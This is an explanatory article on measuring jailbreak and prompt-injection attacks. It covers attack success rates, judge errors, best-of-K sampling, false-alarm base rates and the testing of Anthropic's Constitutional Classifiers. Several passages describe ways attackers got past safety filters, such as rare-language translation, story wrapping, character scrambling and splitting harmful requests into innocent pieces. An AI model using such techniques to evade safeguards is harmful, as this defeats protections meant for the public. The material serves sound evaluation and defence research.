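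He and colleagues explain this by the difference between the number of attacks in a collection and its coverage, meaning how many distinct kinds of attack it contains. Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses. Training on 7,000 attacks that all exploit the same two may leave the other eight open, while training on 4,000 attacks spread over five could fix more of them. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that their attacker met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise argues that a red team should report how many distinct techniques worked as well as how often it succeeded.

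The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the difference is 19 cases against 11. If the two collections were equally useful, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten. The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the agent copies recorded actions instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the worst result of the three attacks, as a number of cases out of 40. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the team's own tool.

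| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but outside the first row the two tools differ by only one or two cases. On Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training. The copying method looks safest in the table partly because it made the agents less useful. After copying with RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, Llama completed only 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

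PIPETTE tries to reward new kinds of attack directly. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The program condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of 32 basic strategies. A second language model then judges how completely the dictionary explains each new attack and gives it a score $E$ between 0 and 1. A successful attack earns an extra reward of

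$$r_{\text{cov}} = 1 - E,$$

and a failed one earns nothing extra. A rewording of a known trick with $E = 0.9$ therefore earns 0.1, while a successful attack of a new kind with $E = 0.2$ earns 0.8. Every 25 training steps the program updates the dictionary, so a new trick soon stops paying.

The same score can show whether an attack tool is still finding new strategies. He and colleagues built dictionaries from each tool's attacks at successive points in training and checked how well each dictionary explained the imitation-chat attacks, which none of the tools had produced. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early stages, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the explanation that the older tools had stopped finding new strategies. But the researchers haven't checked the judging model against human ratings, and PIPETTE was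 trained with this score as a reward.

PIPETTE's better results don't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of attacks either. It found more attacks than the other tools, with 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and its collection was also the most varied by its own measure. A cleaner test would train agents on collections of equal size that differ only in variety. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

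The complete system also changes how the agent learns. As in RETA, the agent reasons about outside material before each action. Extra feedback on individual words teaches it to ignore an injection without abandoning the task. With this training, Qwen completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. On the same 40 cases, the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search fell after training from 70% to 5% against the larger Qwen3.6 27B, and from 92.5% to 10% against GPT-OSS-20B.

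These gains carried over from one benchmark to another, though the two share some tools and include similar goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The models that wrote and judged the attacks in both searches had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or a larger budget might succeed more often. PIPETTE also trained the agent only once, on attacks collected against the original version. It did not repeat the process on the trained agent, so it could have missed weaknesses that the training introduced.

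## What an attack success rate measures

Researchers have published attack success rates from zero to 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, each under a different threat model. To compare two rates, a reader first has to know what each one estimates.

### The quantity behind the number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens attack success rates to the results of medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% of those on an old one are alive after three years, doctors use these percentages to estimate how other patients would do. They would reject a study that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. According to the paper, published comparisons of attacks often make a similar mistake.

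They define a *probabilistic threat model*, which sets out mathematically what a test should estimate. It has three parts:

- a success criterion $s$, which gives the correct verdict on every response, as an expert applying a clear policy would;
- a goal distribution $D$, which describes the goals that attackers might pursue and how likely each one is;
- conditions $C$, which cover the attacker's method, access, knowledge and resources.

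If the attacker has one attempt at each goal, the quantity to estimate is the probability that he succeeds on a goal $g$ drawn from $D$. With $L(g)$ for the system's response to that attempt, this is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{g \sim D}\left[s(L(g), g) = 1\right].$$

Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, so the tester estimates it with the ASR, using a judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of goals in place of $D$. When comparing two systems or two attacks, the tester should change only the system or the attack. Even then, the comparison can fail if the judge or the list of goals is a poor substitute for $s$ or $D$.

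In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many that didn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Jailbreaks in this category were counted as successful more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been answers that the policy permitted.

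### One answer against 392

Two attack success rates can estimate different things. In a 2023 comparison, for example, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 chat model, while the gradient-based search GCG succeeded on 31%.

Generation Exploitation changes the settings the model uses to pick its words, but not the request. The main setting is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and drew eight answers at each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer to send to the judge. With GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and drew a single answer at the end.

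The figure for GCG is therefore a *one-shot* rate, the share of goals on which a single answer succeeds. The figure for Generation Exploitation is close to a *best-of-K* rate, the share of goals on which at least one of $K = 392$ answers succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 chances too, using the strings it produced along the way.

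They then repeated the experiment, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At low temperatures the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so most requests succeed either always or never. At higher temperatures, some requests that used to succeed reliably do so less often, and others go from no chance to a small one. The average hardly changes, but repeated tries can turn a small chance into a success. Most of the method's apparent power thus came from drawing many varied answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may have had some effect of their own there.

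An attack needs to succeed more often than simply repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 policy requests, unchanged, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and text generated at such a high temperature is often incoherent, which can mislead a judge. The 83% is still a good reason to doubt any jailbreak whose designers compare its best of 50 tries with a single try of the plain request.

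Repeating a request can also get past a model's refusals at ordinary settings, so one refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unchanged harmful requests to the same Llama 2 model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, a language model that graded the answers against written criteria counted successes on 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, counted successes on 42%.

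"Best" can also refer to the attack instead of the answer. Researchers use the label "top-1" for several of the rates below:

| Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One-shot | How often does a single attempt at a goal succeed? |
| Best of K answers | On how many goals does at least one of K attempts succeed? |
| Best single attack, new goals | How often does the one attack that did best in development succeed on goals nobody used to choose it? |
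| Best single attack, same goals | How often did the winning attack succeed on the goals used to choose it? |

The success rate of the best-scoring attack is inflated by luck. If a tester tries 50 attacks on the same 50 goals, and each attack has a true success rate of 10%, the best one will typically score about 20%. It would fall back to about 10% on new goals.

### The arithmetic of repetition

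If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An attacker with that chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, 39% in 1,000 and 92% in 5,000.

These figures hold only if every scenario is equally weak. Suppose attacks on two email assistants both have a one-shot success rate of 1%. The first assistant has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, so 100 attempts per scenario will break about 63% of its scenarios. The second always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, so repeated attempts will still break only 1% of its scenarios. The second assistant's owner can fix the one bad scenario, but the first assistant's owner has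 to limit how many attempts anyone can make.

If an attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts, the formula gives the highest possible best-of-K rate for a given average $p$. The actual rate is lower if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the formula's rate, as the attackers in the experiments by Jain and colleagues did over fifteen rounds.

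Attacks vary widely in how often they succeed. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues had a 2024 version of GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against an application built on the same model. Many attacks hardly ever worked, while another group worked fairly often. Running each attack once would have given about the same average success rate but hidden this pattern. It would also have mislabelled some attacks, since an unreliable one can succeed on its only try and a reliable one can fail. GPT-4o also judged whether each attack succeeded, so the exact shape of the distribution is less certain than its unevenness.

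Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this unevenness to predict what a large budget would achieve. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a modest number of tries on each request. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the measured rate with $n$ tries, the predicted rate with a larger number $K$ is

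$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{c}.$$

The exponent $c$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have success probabilities close to zero. If 100 tries per request break 74% of requests and $c$ is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break $1 - 0.26 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 90%. A single try per request breaks about 9% of requests in this example. If every request had the same 9% chance of breaking on each try, 100 tries would break practically all of them.

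In their experiments, 100 tries per request were enough to predict the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. However, the formula implies that the model will eventually comply with every request. If there are some requests it would never comply with, the predictions will be too high for very large numbers of tries. A judge that occasionally mistakes a refusal for a success would hide this problem, because with enough tries it would record a success on every request.

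### Rankings that change with the budget

Some attacks improve faster with repeated attempts than others, so the number of attempts allowed can change which attack has the highest success rate. *Fair ASR* gave 11 attacks the same maximum number of answers from the target and recorded their success after each answer. TAP, an attack in which one language model refines a branching set of prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B after five answers per request. Best-of-N, which scrambles the request's characters at random and tries again, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 answers, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

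Across five target models, Best-of-N had an average success rate of 81.3% after 100 answers. It beat every attack that used an attacker model except ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and embeds them in another task. ReNeLLM reached 98.7% and needed only four answers per request on average, but it made many calls to its attacker model first. An attacker who fears a ban would prefer ReNeLLM, but one short of computing power might not.

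Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches with up to 25 answers in all, while DeepInception received one answer. When both could use at most five answers, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole drop.

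A curve of success against budget would show where one attack overtakes another, which a single rate hides. However, the curves in *Fair ASR* depend on one automated judge, Llama Guard 4. The final gap between Best-of-N and TAP on Llama 3.1 8B is nine requests out of 200, and an attack that collects more answers also gives the judge more chances to wrongly count a success.

### What a judge's errors do to the rate

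Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If $\alpha$ is the true rate for single attempts, the tester should expect to measure

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe but appear different. Attacks succeed half the time against both, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Among 1,000 attacks on each system, 500 really succeed:

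| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The measured rates and the overall accuracy don't reveal the mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar one in practice in 2024. Their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, an error that was rare on other models. The choice of judge could also reverse a ranking. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

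A tester who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$ for system A and $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$ for system B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final result.

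That uncertainty can be large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. If they are 55% and 45%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes ten points in the estimate.

### Why most recorded successes can be false when real ones are rare

The false positive rate matters most when attacks seldom work. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a test program that reported many successful jailbreaks. On inspection, most were refusals that the program had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase it was searching for. The paper gives such pattern-matching judges a true positive rate of roughly 90% and a false positive rate of roughly 30% on modern models, but doesn't show how it measured these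 rates.

Suppose a judge with those error rates reviews 1,000 attempts, of which ten succeeded. It correctly flags nine of the ten, but it also flags 297 of the 990 failures. The measured success rate is 31%, while the true rate is 1%, and only 3% of the flagged attempts succeeded.

A much better judge can still be too inaccurate to test a strong defence. If the true success rate is 0.05%, 10,000 attempts contain five successes. A judge with a 1% FPR would add about 100 false ones, making the measured rate about twenty times too high. A formula can correct the measured rate only if the tester knows the FPR very precisely. If the measured rate is 2% and the TPR is 90%, an FPR of 1% implies a true rate of 1.1%, and an FPR of 2% implies a true rate of zero. Estimating an FPR of about 1.5% to within half a percentage point takes more than 2,000 labelled failures.

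When the success rate is low, a person can usually check every attempt that the judge flags as a success. This removes false positives but doesn't find the successes the judge missed, so a person should also read a random sample of the unflagged attempts. The sample must be large to catch rare misses.

False positives add up when an attack gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% FPR and 50 independent chances to err on each goal will count 39.5% of goals as broken even if no attack ever works. A judge that is accurate enough for a one-shot rate may therefore be useless for a best-of-50 rate. To correct a best-of-50 rate, the TPR and FPR in the correction formula would have to describe the whole procedure, including how it picks the winning answer.

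### Programs, models and people as judges

A program works well as the judge when a successful attack leaves a clear trace, such as a message in the email assistant's outbox. Deciding whether an answer would help someone commit a crime requires understanding the answer, which a program does poorly.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight jailbreak methods, 50 requests and three small open models. The first judge was a program that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third, the grading model that later counted successes on half of the repeated requests, scores whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows five of the eight methods, with rates averaged over the three models.

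| Jailbreak method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight methods according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers to translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing new.

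The classifier counted far more successes than the grading model for translation but none for DeepInception, so it wasn't simply stricter. Nobody has checked the grading model against human labels in this setting, and the same model was also used in building some of the attacks. The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of judge matters, but it can't show which judge's verdicts are correct for each method.

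*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, collected 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people rate them. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of these answers harmless, though the accompanying percentages appear to be swapped. Four other model judges then rated a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

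This result applies only to answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample left out every answer that the first judge had labelled safe, including most plain refusals, which are the easy cases, so it doesn't show that model judges are no better than chance in general. But reports count the flagged answers as successes, so the finding is still serious. The problem is worst for attacks like Best-of-N, which can draw up to 10,000 answers per request and stop at the first one that a judge flags.

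The paper proposes multiplying the measured rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged successes that people confirm. If a judge flags 40% of attacks as successful and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 20%. The tester only has to label the flagged answers, but the correction doesn't account for successes the judge missed.

Precision also differs between kinds of attack, so a correction calculated for one attack may not suit another. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately for 22 categories of attack and puts an interval of plus or minus the judge's error rate around each success rate. If a judge is 80% accurate and the measured rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. This interval allows for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction, but calculating it requires only the judge's accuracy.

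People can recognise an answer that sounds dangerous but is useless, if they know what to look for. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. That rule works for testing whether a model refuses, but testing whether it gives real help to a criminal requires experts and a different rule, and will produce a lower rate. Human rating is also slow and expensive. The paper left out the answers judged safe because labelling them would have used up its budget.

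### Whether the same test gives the same result twice

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the judge Llama Guard 3. It counted a jailbreak as successful only if it was judged successful in all ten of ten verdicts. This lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The rate for PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

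Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, eliminated the drop. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistency and doesn't measure how often the jailbreak would work again. Requiring ten agreeing verdicts also causes harmful answers to be missed, because a judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote would be a fairer way to reduce the inconsistency.

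Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the strict rule during the search for jailbreaks, accepting a candidate only after ten harmful verdicts. These jailbreaks scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-verdict test than those accepted after one. Two laboratories running what they describe as the same attack could therefore report very different rates because they required different numbers of harmful verdicts during the search, without either mentioning the number it used.

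The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, and is inconsistent about whether a higher judge temperature raises or lowers the measured rate. With only 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points.

The target's answers can also vary, even at a temperature of zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Testers who use a commercial model should therefore expect some variation and repeat the complete test, including the search for attacks, to measure it.

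### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest true rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At this level of confidence (95%), a claim that the rate is below 0.05% requires about 6,000 attempts without a success.

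Such a limit is less reassuring if the attacker can also make many attempts. If the true success rate is at the upper limit of $3/n$, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker with $K$ attempts has at most a 5% chance, the tester needs about $60K$ attempts without a success. For the colleague who can try 500 emails on his own mailbox, that is about 30,000 attempts.

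The attempts must also be independent draws from the population the claim is about. A tester might make 100 attempts at each of ten goals and fail every time. If he then claims that few goals of this kind would fall to 100 attempts, his $n$ is ten, not 1,000, and the true share of goals that would fall could be as high as 26%.

A larger $n$ also does not make the limit apply to other kinds of attack. Running more of InjecAgent's fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna would have lowered the calculated limit, but would not have shown that a trained attacker could reach a 36% success rate.

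When there are some successes, a *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Monteuuis and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval because it remains valid when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, where the familiar "plus or minus" formula becomes unreliable. For the three successes in 40 cases against RETA, the interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. With no successes, it runs from zero to about $3.8/n$, slightly wider than the limit above because it allows for error on both sides.

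A larger $n$ narrows the interval but does not correct for a biased judge or a badly chosen list of goals. With a million attempts, the two equally safe systems in the earlier example would still score 46% and 60%, and the intervals would be so narrow that the systems would seem certain to differ in safety.

### What a report of a rate has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their re-analysis because the original records weren't detailed enough. Their recommendations overlap with those of Nguyen and colleagues and of Monteuuis and colleagues. A reader needs to know:

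- what counts as a success, including the threshold if the judge gives a score;
- whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals, and how many attempts each goal received;
- where the goals came from, and whether the tester also used them to develop or choose the attacks;
- the exact version of the system, its instructions, its temperature and the filters around it;
- the attacker's access and resources, including calls to other models and the rule for stopping;
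- how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of attempts;
- who or what judged the answers, with error rates for each system and attack, and whether the same judge guided the search;
- the number of goals, the interval around the rate, and how much it varied when the tester repeated the whole test.

For the email assistant, a usable report might read: "We drew 200 tasks at random from those our office staff perform. An outsider who knew how the filter worked, but could not see its verdicts, sent up to 20 emails per task. In 12 tasks (6%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 10.2%), at least one email made the assistant send the message, according to its outbox. The same request in plain words, sent 20 times, succeeded in two tasks." If the tester also saves every attempt with its answer and verdict, others can recalculate the rate for fewer attempts or a stricter definition of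 success without rerunning the attacks.

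## What a defence costs, and how layered and rule-based defences are tested

An attack success rate should be reported with a measure of how well the system still does its normal work, since an email assistant that is switched off has an attack success rate of zero. Both figures have to come from the same settings, because with almost any defence a developer can improve one by making the other worse.

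### What to measure besides attacks

AgentDojo's two utility figures, with and without an attack, measure some of a defence's drawbacks. Utility under attack can differ sharply between defences. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks under attack with no defence, 70% with Prompt Sandwiching, and 32% with a detector. The detector aborts the run when it flags a tool's output, which stops the user's task as well as the attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working could do so by planting anything that triggers the detector.

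A filter usually gives each input a score and blocks those that score above a threshold its owner picks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs, so a comparison of two filters is fair only if both have the same false positive rate.

Defences also make a system slower and more expensive to use. A filter that must read a complete answer before the user sees any of it adds a delay, even if it costs little to run. Calling a second model before each action adds both delay and cost.

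### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless emails, and one email in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million emails, it does the following:

| | Attacks | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 |

The filter raises about 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. If $b$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

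$$\frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)},$$

where TPR is the share of attacks that the filter catches and FPR is its false positive rate. Here the result is 0.94%. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless emails, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real. A figure from such a test set therefore says very little about how the filter will behave in an office.

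Catching every attack would barely help, because the defence would still raise 100 false alarms for each attack it caught. To get down to one false alarm per attack caught, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged emails. If the filter deletes them, the office loses 1% of its legitimate mail. If someone spends two minutes checking each one, finding 95 attacks takes about 336 hours. A less wasteful option is to send flagged emails to a slower, more accurate second filter, which processes only about 1% of the mail.

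### Whether layers fail together

Developers often stack several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In general, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

$$P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2),$$

where $M_1$ means that the first filter misses it, and $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance that the second filter misses an attack that the first has missed. A tester has to measure these conditional rates by taking the attacks that passed one filter and counting how many pass the next.

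The rates can be much higher than 10%. Suppose 5% of attacks use a disguise that none of the three filters can read, and each filter independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but just over 5% of attacks get past all three, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. An adaptive attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time and get every attack past all three filters.

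False alarms also add up. If each of the three filters flags 1% of legitimate emails and any one of them can block an email, the office loses up to 3% of its legitimate emails.

Filters that check different things are less likely to miss the same attacks, but this helps only if the attack passes through them. Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. For example, three filters on the user's messages can't detect a false entry in the agent's long-term memory.

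### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a layered defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two filters around a chat model, one for the user's input and one for the model's answer. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would give a non-expert detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

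The developers first write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, it allows high-school chemistry but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers for every category, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the filters on these examples and on a large collection of harmless queries. After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that likelihood gets too high. Users can therefore still read an answer while the model is writing it.

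For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The best reports also mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to collect points. One report appeared to beat the filters completely because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter was triggered. A test of the filters alone would have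 missed that error.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use. According to Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant.

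The average also doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. If a filter refuses 0.38% of all conversations, and every refusal falls on the 2% that concern chemistry, it refuses 19% of chemistry conversations.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by the filters, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because a program graded their answers immediately and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

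The two results are compatible. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there is more than a one-in-four chance that they will find none in 4,720 hours. The failure to find one in the prototype was therefore not strong evidence that none existed, even leaving aside the prototype's 44% refusal rate.

### The cheaper successor

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found two general ways around the two-filter design. They could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that nobody could interpret it without seeing the question. Both filters were vulnerable because each checked only half of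 the exchange.

The remedy was a single "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team put a filter in front that costs a third as much as the exchange filter and sends it only about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two filters cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what the exchange filter would cost on all traffic. Because a flag from the first filter leads only to a second check, that filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

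The final version replaces the first-stage filter with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to internal values that the protected model already computes as it writes. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

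The table gives Anthropic's own results for the four designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Attack queries | Serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
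| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify, but the gains in the other columns are less certain. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the team's rebuilt version of the old filters, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses more often than the two intermediate ones.

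The final system also has the lowest rate of serious flaws, at 0.005 per thousand queries, but that rate is based on a single flaw found in 198,000 queries. If the system were no better than the old pair, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 flaws in that many queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The 1,736 hours of testing are therefore modest evidence of an improvement. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the last two designs, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

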